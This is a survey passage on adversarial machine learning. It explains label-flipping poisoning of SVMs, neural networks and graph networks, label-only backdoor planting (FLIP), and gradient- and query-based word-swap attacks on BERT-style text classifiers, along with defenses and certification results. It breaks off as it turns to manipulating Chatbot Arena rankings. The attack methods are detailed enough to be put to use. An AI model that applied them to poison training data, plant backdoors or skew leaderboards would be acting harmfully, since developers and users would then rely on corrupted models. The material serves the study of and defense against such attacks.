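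Xiao, Biggio and colleagues explain that a bounded kernel limits how much an attacker can achieve by moving a training point to an extreme position. This limit is irrelevant to an attacker who only flips labels, because the points never move. A curved boundary may even be easier to bend around a few wrong labels. The bound is also loose. With $C = 1$ and a kernel of at most 1, each training point can contribute up to 1 to the score of a nearby input, which is as much as the score of a point on the margin, and the attacker can flip twenty labels.

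The evidence that the RBF kernel is more vulnerable is weaker. It comes from the artificial data and from the 2012 runs, which fixed the weight of the loss at 1. With tuned parameters on the five real datasets, the attacks had similar effects on both kernels. So a bounded kernel gave no protection, but it did not consistently increase the damage.

Biggio and colleagues had proposed a different defense in 2011, which corrects the kernel matrix and, unlike label sanitization, leaves suspicious labels in place. The correction replaces the products $y_i y_j k(x_i,x_j)$ in the SVM's training problem with their expected values under random label flips. If each label flips independently with probability $\mu$, each term for two different points is multiplied by $(1-2\mu)^2$, which is 0.64 for $\mu = 0.1$. The diagonal terms stay the same because $y_i^2 = 1$. The relatively larger diagonal penalizes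 large individual weights, so the classifier relies less on any single point.

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out that flips are not guaranteed to be independent and equally likely in practice. An attacker's flips are neither, and when Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted alfa to the corrected SVM, they found that the SVM withstood random noise but that the attack still greatly degraded it.

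### Exact answers for small problems

None of the four attacks comes with a guarantee, so a failed attack does not prove that an SVM is safe. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) solve a version of the problem exactly. For an SVM without the term $b$, they determine whether any $K$ flips can change the prediction for one given input. Because SVM training is convex, they can replace the inner training problem with the conditions that define its solution, the same conditions that alfa-cr differentiates. Binary variables record each label and whether each weight is at 0 or at $C$. Linear constraints replace the products of labels and weights, which gives a mixed-integer linear program that standard solvers can handle. This program accounts for every possible change of group instead of assuming there is none.

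According to Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, the method is practical only for a few hundred training points. They also show that when $C$ is small enough, the fewest label flips that change a prediction can be found in polynomial time.

If $C\sum_j |k(x_i,x_j)| < 1$ for every training point $i$, then no training point's score can reach 1 under any labelling, so every point stays in the error group with weight $C$ whichever labels are flipped. The score of an input $x$ is then $C\sum_i y_i k(x_i,x)$, and flipping label $i$ changes it by exactly $-2C\,y_i k(x_i,x)$. These changes add exactly, so an attacker only needs to sort the flips by how far each moves the score towards the opposite sign, then make them in that order until the sign changes. For 200 training points and an RBF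 kernel, any $C$ below 0.005 is small enough. The artificial experiments used $C = 1$, where points change groups and sorting no longer guarantees the best flips.

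## Steering a neural network by changing only its labels

An attacker computes the alfa-cr gradient by solving a linear system with one unknown per margin point of the SVM. For a neural network, the system has one unknown per parameter, so solving it exactly is impractical. Approximating the Hessian reduces the computation, but the attacker still has to predict which parameters training will reach, and a network with many flat directions may reach different ones.

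An attacker can instead target the next training step, which moves the parameters by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the average loss on a batch of examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because $g$ depends directly on the labels, the attacker can choose labels that make it point in a harmful direction. This surrogate objective is called gradient alignment.

### New flips in every round

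*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) applies the idea to distributed training, where many workers compute gradients on their own data and a server averages them to update a shared model. In each round, the attacker controls the labels of a fraction $k$ of the batch and may flip at most a fraction $b$ of those, so the flipped labels make up at most a fraction $\rho = kb$ of the whole batch. The attacker cannot alter images, add or remove examples, send an invented gradient or change the server's optimizer.

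In other respects this attacker is powerful. They see the model's parameters and gradients in every round and choose new flips each time, after the old ones revert to their original labels. A budget of 5 percent therefore does not limit how many different labels they can flip over the whole of training. In an earlier version of the paper, the attacker received a new random subset of the data in each of 200 epochs. If each subset contains 5 percent of the data, a given example has a $0.95^{200}$ chance, or about 1 in 28,500, of never appearing in any of them. An attacker who can corrupt a stored dataset only once, before training, has far less control over the model's training.

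The attacker wants the final model to have a high loss on clean data, but that depends on the flips in all rounds together. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi therefore use a one-step surrogate. In each round, the attacker chooses labels $\tilde y$ within the budget to solve

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \langle \Delta,\, g(\tilde y)\rangle,$$

where $\Delta$ is a reference direction. There are two options:

- In an untargeted attack, $\Delta = g^H$, the honest gradient that the server would have computed without any flips. To first order, the training step changes the clean loss by $-\eta\langle g^H, g\rangle$, so a negative inner product means that the step makes the model worse.
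- In a targeted attack, $\Delta = \theta^{\text{target}} - \theta_t$, the direction from the current parameters to a model the attacker has picked in advance. One such target was a digit classifier trained with every label shifted by one. A negative inner product moves the parameters closer to the target, provided the step is small.

### Why sorting solves the one-step problem

In logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the model gives example $i$ the probability $p_i = \sigma(\theta^\top x_i)$ of having label 1, and the gradient of its loss is

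$$\nabla_\theta \ell_i = (p_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Flipping the label from 1 to 0 adds $x_i$ to this gradient, and flipping it from 0 to 1 subtracts $x_i$. The probability $p_i$ cancels, so a flip has the same effect on the gradient whether or not the model was confident. In a batch of $N$ examples, the flip lowers the attacker's objective by $\Gamma_i / N$, with

$$\Gamma_i = (1 - 2y_i)\,\langle \Delta, x_i\rangle.$$

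The server averages the gradients, and the parameters stay fixed within a round, so the gains from several flips add exactly. The attacker therefore does best by sorting the controlled examples by $\Gamma_i$ and flipping those with the largest positive values until the budget runs out. Suppose four examples have labels 1, 0, 1 and 0 and inner products $-3$, 2, 1 and $-4$ with $\Delta$. Their gains are 3, 2, $-1$ and $-4$, so an attacker with a budget of three flips uses only two, on the first two examples.

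With more than two classes, $\Delta$ has one row $\Delta_c$ per class. The gain is the largest value of $\langle\Delta_c, x_i\rangle$ over all classes, minus the value for the original label.

The gain also equals $\Gamma_i = -\Delta^\top(\nabla_\theta\bar\ell_i - \nabla_\theta\ell_i)$, which is the influence estimate $g_i$ with $\Delta$ in place of $s = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta F$. Without the curvature $H$, the attacker lacks information about which directions the rest of the data constrain only weakly. Recomputing the ranking in every round partly makes up for this.

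The sum remains exact for deep networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, because that loss is linear in the label. But the attacker needs each example's gradient with respect to every parameter. To reduce computation, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest treating the activations of the last hidden layer as the features $x_i$ and ranking the examples by their effect on the final layer alone. Their proof of optimality doesn't cover the earlier layers. It also applies only to a single round, because the best flip now may lead to a model that is harder to damage later.

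### What five percent of the labels can do

Suppose that all examples push the parameters in the same direction with equal strength, and that the model gives each correct label the probability $q$. With clean labels, the average push is $1-q$, and flipping a share $\rho$ of the labels reduces it by $\rho$. At $q = 0.5$, flipping 5 percent of the labels slows training by a tenth. At $q = 0.98$, the same flips subtract 0.05 from a push of only 0.02, so the parameters move backwards until $q$ falls to 0.95, where the model still classifies every example correctly. To cause errors with so few flips, the attacker needs directions in which the honest examples push against each other or hardly push at all.

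Real image data evidently have such directions. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi attacked logistic regression, softmax regression and a two-layer network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Optimized flips did substantially more damage than random flips with the same budget. In the earlier version of the paper, flipping 5 percent of the labels lowered the test accuracy of ten-class softmax regression by 10 to 19 percent, averaged over six runs. That version did not always find the best flips because it ranked examples by the score of the best new label without subtracting the score of the original one, an error the current version corrects.

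For the same product $kb$, an attacker can do more damage by flipping a small share of many accessible labels than a large share of a few. In a batch of 1,600 examples with $\rho$ at 5 percent, the attacker can flip up to 80 labels. If $k$ is 5 percent and $b$ is 100 percent, they control exactly 80 examples and can only choose which of those to leave unflipped. If $k$ is 50 percent and $b$ is 10 percent, they can choose the best 80 of 800 to flip.

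If the inputs aren't normalized, examples with large feature vectors dominate the ranking regardless of their direction, which can narrow the attack's advantage over random label flips. With normalized data, the attacker's gradients were on average between 0.04 and 2.8 percent longer than those of honest workers, so a server that only checks for unusually large gradients would probably miss them.

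### The gap to an attacker who can send any gradient

If a server averages the gradients of 100 workers, one worker who can send any vector can choose the update by sending 100 times the average they want, minus the sum of the other workers' gradients. An attacker who can only flip labels can move the average by at most $\rho R$, where $R$ is the length of the longest feature vector, and only in directions that are linear combinations of the feature vectors of the examples they control.

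Servers can defend against attacks by replacing the mean with the median of each coordinate, or with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. These rules neutralize an extreme vector from one worker, so gradient attackers use subtler methods. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's version of the Little Is Enough attack, each malicious worker takes the honest workers' mean gradient and shifts every coordinate by three standard deviations in the direction opposite its sign. Label flips did nearly as much damage as this attack under both the median and the trimmed mean, although the ranking rule is optimal only for the plain mean.

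The comparison somewhat favors label flipping. It matches the share of flipped labels to the share of malicious workers, from 5 to 45 percent, so whenever $b$ is below 1, the label attacker has access to more of the data than the gradient attacker. Both attackers also know the model's state in every round. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without this knowledge could train a local copy of the model and choose flips against that copy, but they expect this attack to be weaker.

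### FLIP: imitating a backdoored model

Two years earlier, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) had shown in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker can steer a network without seeing it during training. Their attack instead plants a backdoor, which makes a model misclassify images that contain a chosen trigger and behave normally otherwise. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the trigger was a faint wave pattern meant to make the model classify a truck as a deer. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images. In FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), the attacker changes only labels, once, before training begins, so the victim's model is not exposed to the trigger until somebody uses it.

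The attacker first trains expert models in the usual way, on the clean data plus 5,000 trucks that carry the trigger and the label "deer", and saves checkpoints along the way. They then look for labels that make the clean images produce the same training steps. From a saved checkpoint $\theta_j$, they take one gradient step on the expert's batch, reaching $\theta_{j+1}$. They take another on the same batch with the triggers removed and with adjustable labels, reaching $\phi_{j+1}$. The attacker minimizes the mismatch

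$$\frac{\|\theta_{j+1} - \phi_{j+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{j+1} - \theta_j\|^2} = \frac{\|g_{\text{expert}} - g_{\text{labels}}\|^2}{\|g_{\text{expert}}\|^2}.$$

The two sides are equal because both steps start at the same point with the same learning rate. This method, called trajectory matching, is therefore a form of gradient alignment that the attacker repeats at checkpoints throughout the expert's training. The attacker only has to differentiate through one step at a time. If the match were perfect at every step, training on the new labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly, but in practice the two paths drift apart.

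Sorting does not solve this problem because the attacker wants to match a whole vector, including its length, and two labels that each help may overshoot together. Jha and colleagues therefore give each image a soft label, a probability distribution over the ten classes, and improve it by gradient descent. To turn the soft labels back into hard ones, they score each image by its largest logit (the unnormalized score behind each probability) for a wrong class minus its logit for the correct class. They then change the labels of the highest-scoring images to the wrong class with the largest logit.

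The table shows results for ResNet-32, a small image classifier with about half a million parameters, trained on 50,000 images. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Flipped labels | Accuracy on clean images | Trucks with trigger classified as deer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4 | 0.1 |
| 150 | 92.3 | 12.4 |
| 300 | 92.1 | 54.9 |
| 500 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| 1,000 | 90.7 | 99.4 |
| 1,500 | 89.9 | 99.8 |

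The attack's success depends heavily on which images are relabelled. Labelling 1,000 random trucks as deer gave a success rate of only 16 percent. Relabelling all 5,000 trucks raised the success rate to 95 percent but lowered clean accuracy to 83 percent. The trigger also matters. With a trigger that changes three pixels, 1,500 label flips gave a success rate of only 30 percent.

The flips also work on models the attacker did not plan for. Labels that Jha and colleagues optimized for a ResNet-32 had a success rate of 98 percent on a larger ResNet-18, and 40 percent on a pretrained vision transformer when the victim retrained only its last layer. Knowing the training data mattered more than knowing the model. With 1,500 flips, an attacker who had a fifth of the victim's training images reached 22 percent, while one who had two fifths reached 74 percent.

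Attackers can also match gradients by changing inputs instead of labels. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) alter the inputs of correctly labelled examples until their gradient resembles the one that mislabelled examples would produce. They use this to make a model forget a task it learned earlier.

### What hardening the labels costs

Jha and colleagues also trained models directly on the soft labels, which shows how much rounding weakens the attack. They controlled the attack's strength by mixing in the true label with a weight between 0 and 1. These are the success rates for the wave trigger, in percent.

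| Weight of true label | ResNet-32, soft | ResNet-32, hardened | ResNet-18, soft | ResNet-18, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.2 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 89.7 |
| 0.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| 0.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 86.1 | 57.3 |
| 0.9 | 25.3 | 29.2 | 33.6 | 3.9 |

Hardening barely reduced the attack's success on ResNet-32. On ResNet-18 it reduced success by 3 to 6 points when the attack was strong and by about 30 points when it was weak. Clean accuracy barely changed on either network. Jha and colleagues also tried a penalty that favours a few large label changes, so that rounding should discard less, but it made little or no difference.

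In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to each class. An attacker who supplies the teacher can therefore pass on soft labels without rounding them. Developers had regarded distillation on clean images as a defense against backdoors, and it did stop an ordinary backdoor in the teacher, which had a success rate of only 0.2 percent in the student.

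### Finding the flipped labels

Jha and colleagues tested three defenses that search the trained model's internal features for suspicious examples. With 1,500 flips and the wave trigger, the attack still succeeded 79 and 86 percent of the time against two of them. The third, SPECTRE, which uses robust statistics to find outliers, reduced the success rate to 1.7 percent.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack, with a 99.7 percent success rate, and SPECTRE's success against it. But SPECTRE had to delete 10,000 of the 50,000 training images to remove at most 1,500 bad labels. Dey and Islam attribute the excess deletions to SPECTRE's use of features from the victim's network. That network has learned to fit the flipped labels, so the features of a truck labelled "deer" have moved closer to those of deer. They instead used features from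 DINOv2, a public image model trained without the dataset's labels, and deleted images that resembled another class more than their labelled class. After they deleted 2,981 images and retrained the network, the attack's success rate was 0.2 percent.

On a harder pair of classes, dogs misclassified as cats, the same method only reduced the attack's success rate from 95 to 24 percent. A model trained on clean labels makes this mistake 6 percent of the time. Dey and Islam also simulated an attacker who knows the defense and selects only flips that the defense scores as unsuspicious. The defense then found 1.4 percent of the flips, but avoiding detection made the attack much weaker. Its success rate was about 24 percent after a defender deleted the most suspicious 5 percent of the data, and only four or five points higher without any defense.

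### Graph neural networks and the random baseline

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and bases each prediction partly on the node's neighbours. Often only a few nodes have labels, so each label has a large effect on training. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, tried every possible label flip on a tiny version of the Cora-ML dataset and found that a single flip could lower accuracy from 81 to 64 percent.

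Exhaustive search is impractical on larger graphs, and several earlier attacks used relaxations. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) attacks label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges of a graph and has a closed-form solution. In the version that Lingam and colleagues tested, the attacker gives each label a probability of flipping and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. A later attack, LAFAK, takes a similar approach with a simplified network and replaces further parts of the problem with smooth approximations. A third, the maximum gradient attack, greedily flips the labels with the largest gradients.

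All three attacks had looked strong in tests that kept the defender from acting sensibly. For instance, the tests used network settings tuned for clean data, and training sets with equal numbers from each class, even though the classes in the graph differ in size. When Lingam and colleagues let the defender try just 20 settings, accuracy recovered noticeably. The maximum gradient attack, supposedly the best available, then did no better than random label flips at budgets of 5 and 15 percent. Switching to randomly drawn training sets changed the results of the optimized attacks by up to 17 percent, and those of random flips by less.

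One flaw in earlier tests put attackers at a disadvantage by giving the defender a clean validation set. This set was often several times larger than the training set, with 500 validation labels and 140 training labels on Cora-ML. A defender with that many trustworthy labels would simply train on them. When Lingam and colleagues poisoned the validation labels as well, every attack became stronger. With all the corrections applied, LAFAK was still about 9 percent weaker on Cora-ML than under the old procedure.

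Their own attack also replaces the network with a simpler model, but one for which they can choose the flips exactly. They remove the nonlinear steps from the network and train it by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. Its trained parameters are a fixed matrix times the labels, so the predictions for the test nodes are linear in the labels too:

$$\hat Y_{\text{test}} = M H.$$

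Here each row of $H$ marks the class of one training node, and $M$ depends only on the graph and the node features. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the total score that the test nodes give to their correct classes. Changing training node $i$ from class $y$ to class $c$ lowers this total by $w_{iy} - w_{ic}$, where $w_{ic}$ is the sum of $M_{ui}$ over all test nodes $u$ of class $c$. The reductions from separate label changes add exactly, even after retraining, because the Hessian of ridge regression does not depend on the labels. Lingam and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem has an optimal solution with whole labels, so rounding adds no error. The only error comes from using the simple model in place of the real network.

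Their new attacks, which include a family based on meta-learning, were up to about 8 percent stronger than the best earlier one. They also found that attacks did more damage when limited to swapping labels between two classes than when they could use any class. Extra options can't hurt an ideal attacker, so the unrestricted attacks must have been choosing poor flips. LAFAK owed some of its strength to this restriction, which its designers had imposed because their implementation supported only two classes.

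There is still little research on defenses for graphs. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) calls label poisoning of graphs underexplored and lists little earlier work on robustness to it beyond one 2020 paper and the certificates of Sabanayagam and colleagues.

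## Swapping words to fool a text classifier

An attacker who alters the input of a trained model can measure the effect of any change exactly by running the model once, without having to predict the outcome of a training run. But text is discrete, as labels are, so the attacker can only replace one word or character with another, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A 20-word sentence with 10 acceptable substitutes for each word has about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ altered versions.

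The classifiers in this research sort reviews into positive and negative, news stories into topics, or pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first. Most attackers only make swaps that roughly preserve the meaning, because a classifier that changes its answer when "good" becomes "bad" hasn't made a mistake.

### Why a small step rounds back to the same word

A neural text classifier first converts each token (a word, part of a word or character) into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The rest of the network is differentiable in these numbers, so the attacker can compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the current token's embedding $e_a$, just as for a pixel. However, only isolated points in the embedding space correspond to real tokens.

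Suppose the attacker takes a step $\alpha g$ and rounds to the nearest token. Expanding the squared distances shows that the nearest token is the one with the largest value of

$$g^\top(e_b - e_a) - \frac{\|e_b - e_a\|^2}{2\alpha}.$$

The current token scores 0. When $\alpha$ is small, the distance term makes every other token's score negative, so the text doesn't change. To cause a swap, even a step aimed straight at another token must cover more than half the distance to it. If the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction to that token is 0.1, the step must be more than five times as long as the distance to the token.

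The attack in *SemAttack* (2022) repeats such steps and maps the result back to tokens after each one. Most tokens stay the same, which suits an attacker who wants few changes. By contrast, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) describes an earlier method that replaced every token with its nearest neighbour and produced incoherent text.

### Scoring every swap with one gradient

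Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, skipped the small step and estimated the effect of each complete swap. They represent a character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. Swapping $a$ for $b$ moves the 1, so the estimated change in loss is the derivative at position $b$ minus the derivative at position $a$. In terms of embeddings, this is

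$$g^\top(e_b - e_a),$$

the score above without the distance term. One forward and one backward pass through the model provide this estimate for every swap at every position. A text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 allow 13,800 single swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own run.

To make several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search that kept the ten most promising altered texts at each stage. They recomputed the gradient after every swap and ranked the texts by the sum of their estimated gains, not by their true loss.

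A 2017 attack targeted a character-level classifier trained on 120,000 news articles in four categories. By changing at most 10 percent of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of articles, even when success required 90 percent confidence in the wrong answer. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one article switched the classifier's label from world news, at 57 percent confidence, to science, at 95 percent. Human readers barely noticed such changes, and their median accuracy fell from 87.5 to 85.7 percent.

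The same rule rarely worked on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word. With one or two swaps, they fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2 percent of those it had classified correctly. Character swaps probably worked better largely because more replacements were allowed. They only had to produce a string outside the vocabulary, while most words have few close synonyms.

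Training on altered texts reduced the character attack's success rate from 98 to 69 percent, while training on perturbed embeddings that matched no real text reduced it only to 87 percent. The test favors the first defense because that defense was trained on the same kind of attack.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues used the gradient to shortlist candidate words, then added a check by running the model on each candidate and keeping the best by actual loss. Checking more candidates greatly improved the results on a sentiment classifier. With 20 candidates per position, they found three words that, when placed at the start of every positive review, cut the classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. They also tried taking a small gradient step and rounding to the nearest word, but this converged more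 slowly.

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) still uses the two-stage procedure, in an attack on text search. It shortlists 100 tokens by gradient and then tests each one, because the gradient score is only an approximation.

### One position and three words

An example with one word position and one-dimensional embeddings shows why the check matters. Let the loss be $L(e) = e - e^2$, with the current word at $e = 0$ and two possible replacements at 0.4 and 1. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated gains from the two swaps are 0.4 and 1.

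| Replacement at | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The word at 1 ranks first by gradient, although swapping it in gains nothing. Recomputing the gradient after the swap does not help, because the slope at 1 is $-1$, which gives an estimated gain of 1 for returning to 0 and only 0.6 for moving to 0.4. An attacker who always takes the top-ranked word therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Running the model on both replacements identifies the better one, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the attacker tests only a shortlist, and this works only if the shortlist includes the good token.

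Taking a step and rounding to the nearest word can do better here. Any step between 0.2 and 0.7 lands closest to the word at 0.4. The distance term is an estimate of the curvature, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the estimate is exact, so the score equals the true gain. In a real network the curvature varies with direction, so no single step size is right for all tokens.

Unlike in label poisoning, the parameters never move, so the whole error comes from the curvature of the loss between one token and another.

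### Optimizing a distribution over words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) replaces the discrete choice of token at each position with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, which the attacker optimizes. A matrix $\Theta$ holds a score for every token at every position, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and all others with 0, which gives the original a probability of about 84 or 99 percent in a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

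The attacker wants texts drawn from this distribution to fool the model, but drawing a token is a jump with no useful derivative. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. Adding random noise $G_{ij}$ from a Gumbel distribution to each score and taking the highest total selects tokens with exactly the right probabilities. The relaxation replaces "take the highest" with another softmax:

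$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + G_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + G_{iv})/T\big)}.$$

The model then receives a mixture of embeddings, $\sum_j \tilde\pi_{ij}\, e_j$, and the gradient is backpropagated to $\Theta$. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had used the same technique to train a network that generates altered texts.

The temperature $T$ controls how close the mixture is to a single token. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73 and 27 percent at $T = 1$, while at $T = 0.1$ the first has 99.995 percent. The input is then almost a real token, but the derivative of the first weight with respect to its own score has fallen from 0.197 to 0.00045, which gives the attacker little gradient to use. A high temperature gives useful gradients, but the mixed inputs don't correspond to any text.

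Mixtures can go wrong, as the three-word example shows. An equal mixture of the words at 0 and 1 has the embedding 0.5 and a loss of 0.25, which is higher than the loss of any of the three words. Sampling from that mixture returns one of the two words, and both have a loss of 0.

After 100 optimization steps, Guo and colleagues therefore sample up to 100 texts, test each one on the model, and stop at the first that it misclassifies. Repeated sampling makes the attack much less sensitive to a poor relaxation. If each independent draw had only a 5 percent chance of success, 100 draws would produce at least one success 99.4 percent of the time.

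In 2021 Guo and colleagues tested the attack on ready-made classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. It reduced their accuracy from 95.1 to 2.5 percent on news topics and from 93.0 to 3.0 percent on film reviews. Two extra terms in the objective encouraged fluent text and similar meaning, but they did not always preserve the right answer. In one published example, the attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". This changes the sentence's meaning, so the classifier's new answer may be correct.

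*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) relaxes two sets of variables, one for which positions to change and another for which substitutes to use. It computes the loss on text sampled from these variables, which reduces the mismatch between mixtures and real text. On a BERT sentiment classifier, the attack succeeded 93.5 percent of the time and took 3.65 seconds per text. The attack by Guo and colleagues succeeded 85.7 percent of the time and took 11.44 seconds. Three query-only attacks did about as well as that attack, at 82.8 to 86.6 percent, in under two seconds. Against a classifier trained to resist one of these three, both gradient attacks did better than all the query-only ones. The comparison does not isolate the value of the gradient, because Guo and colleagues search the whole vocabulary while the other attacks choose from shorter lists of substitutes.

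Computing the loss on real tokens moves the error into the gradient, which still has to update continuous variables. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) measures this mismatch in a method for steering text generation. The error grows sharply with entropy (how evenly probability is spread over tokens) and makes the gradients unreliable. An attacker's gradients would therefore be least reliable where the choice of word is still most open.

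### Searching by queries alone

An attacker without access to the parameters can still submit altered texts and observe the class probabilities. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of searching for successful swaps while holding the permitted substitutes constant. Greedy search makes the best single swap at each step, while beam search keeps several altered texts. Another method uses fewer queries by ranking the words by importance once, then trying substitutes in that order. Particle swarm optimization mutates and recombines a population of 60 texts.

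The table shows results for BERT on Yelp reviews and on sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, with no limit on queries. The query counts are averages for successful attacks.

| Search method | Yelp, success | Yelp, queries | SNLI, success | SNLI, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 93.2% | 3,668 | 87.3% | 77 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 89.4% | 125 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 89.1% | 398 |
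| Words ranked by masking | 92.3% | 344 | 85.1% | 47 |
| Words ranked by gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 68.4% | 25 |
| Words in random order | 72.3% | 279 | 82.6% | 30 |

When Yoo and colleagues gave all methods the same query limit, the ranking methods succeeded more often at low limits on both review datasets, but greedy and beam search overtook them at higher limits. On the short SNLI texts, ranking the words often did not help enough to justify the queries it used.

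Ranking words by gradient did surprisingly badly. On SNLI it was worse than a random order, and in 12 of 15 comparisons, ranking words by masking or deleting them worked at least as well. This is probably because Yoo and colleagues ranked each word by the length of its gradient, which measures sensitivity to a tiny change in the worst direction, while the available synonyms may all lie in other directions. HotFlip scores specific replacements, so this result is not direct evidence against it.

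The permitted substitutes affected the success rate more than the search method did. The same greedy search on the same Yelp classifier succeeded 39.5, 63.2 or 93.2 percent of the time, depending on its synonym source and similarity rules.

An attacker can also query the model instead of using the gradient. In an algorithm from *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), the attacker measures how much each of several neighbouring words changes the loss and divides each change by the distance to that word to get a slope. The attacker then adds up the directions to these words, weighted by their slopes, moves along the sum, and takes the nearest word. In the three-word example, the slopes are $0.24/0.4 = 0.6$ and $0/1 = 0$, so the attacker takes a step of 0.6, and the nearest word is the correct one at 0.4. A slope measured over the full distance to a real word includes the curvature that the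 derivative omits.

An attacker who sees only the predicted class has less information. According to *LBA* (2026), several earlier attacks in this setting estimated gradients in embedding space, and at least one later method tried to correct for the inaccuracy of these estimates. *LBA* itself searches by sampling. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares such attacks at equal limits of 50 to 500 queries on a version of the language model Qwen2.5 trained to classify film reviews. Its own query-only method had the highest success rate, and its lead grew as the limit increased.

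Guo and colleagues showed in 2021 that a gradient attack can also need fewer queries. They optimized the distribution on GPT-2, a model they could inspect, and tested the samples on BERT. On news topics, this left BERT with 8.8 percent accuracy after an average of 107 queries, while three query-only attacks left it with 10.6 to 13.0 percent after 213 to 419 queries. The 107 queries don't include the roughly 1,000 forward and backward passes per text on GPT-2, which the attacker can run privately.

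*WADBERT* (2026) tested five attacks on a classifier that detects malicious web traffic. The attack that ordered words by gradient succeeded most often on both datasets, but it also had access to the model's parameters, and its query count is not comparable with those of the other attacks.

### How well token gradients rank real swaps

The most detailed recent test of the swap estimate is in *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), an interpretability paper that looks for short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The objective is the feature's activation instead of a classifier's loss, but the estimate for each swap is the same as in HotFlip.

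For 50 features, researchers took texts from earlier optimization runs and drew 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. Swaps near the top of this ranking were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom. However, the top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the total gain, because a few of their swaps were exceptionally good. This supports keeping a long shortlist and checking each candidate rather than trusting the single best score.

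The gradient can still be useful despite the even spread, since all 1,024 tokens come from the top half a percent of Gemma's vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens were more often improvements. They also drew swaps from the model's predictions of likely words. Many of these helped despite ranks so poor that a gradient shortlist would have excluded them, and the tokens at the bottom of the ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting.

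Gradient-guided swaps found a stronger activation than a beam search without gradients on only 56 percent of 486 features. They did better in the model's early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. Cardoso and colleagues propose a method that starts from a beam search, then mixes gradient swaps with swaps from the model's predictions. This method beat the purely gradient-guided one on 70 percent of features.

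Even with a better ranking, tokens may still do worse than continuous vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searches for 20 added tokens that produce a target internal state, one that makes a language model answer in German. Replacing the tokens with 20 freely optimized vectors gave success rates of 97 and 93 percent on two small models at the standard strength, better than the discrete search. The paper attributes the difference to the search over tokens. But free vectors can reach points that no sequence of real tokens can, so some of the difference might remain even with a perfect search.

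## Changing a ranking built from pairwise votes

Changing a vote on a leaderboard shifts the fitted scores of all the competitors, whereas swapping a word changes one answer of a fixed model. The attacker therefore has to predict the outcome of a training run, as in label poisoning. This training run is small, with one parameter per competitor and a convex loss, so anyone with the votes can refit the scores and check a prediction exactly. It is harder to choose which of thousands or millions of votes to change when the goal is a rank, which changes in discrete steps.

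Most of this research concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where a user submits a prompt, reads responses from two randomly chosen, anonymous language models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

### From votes to ranks

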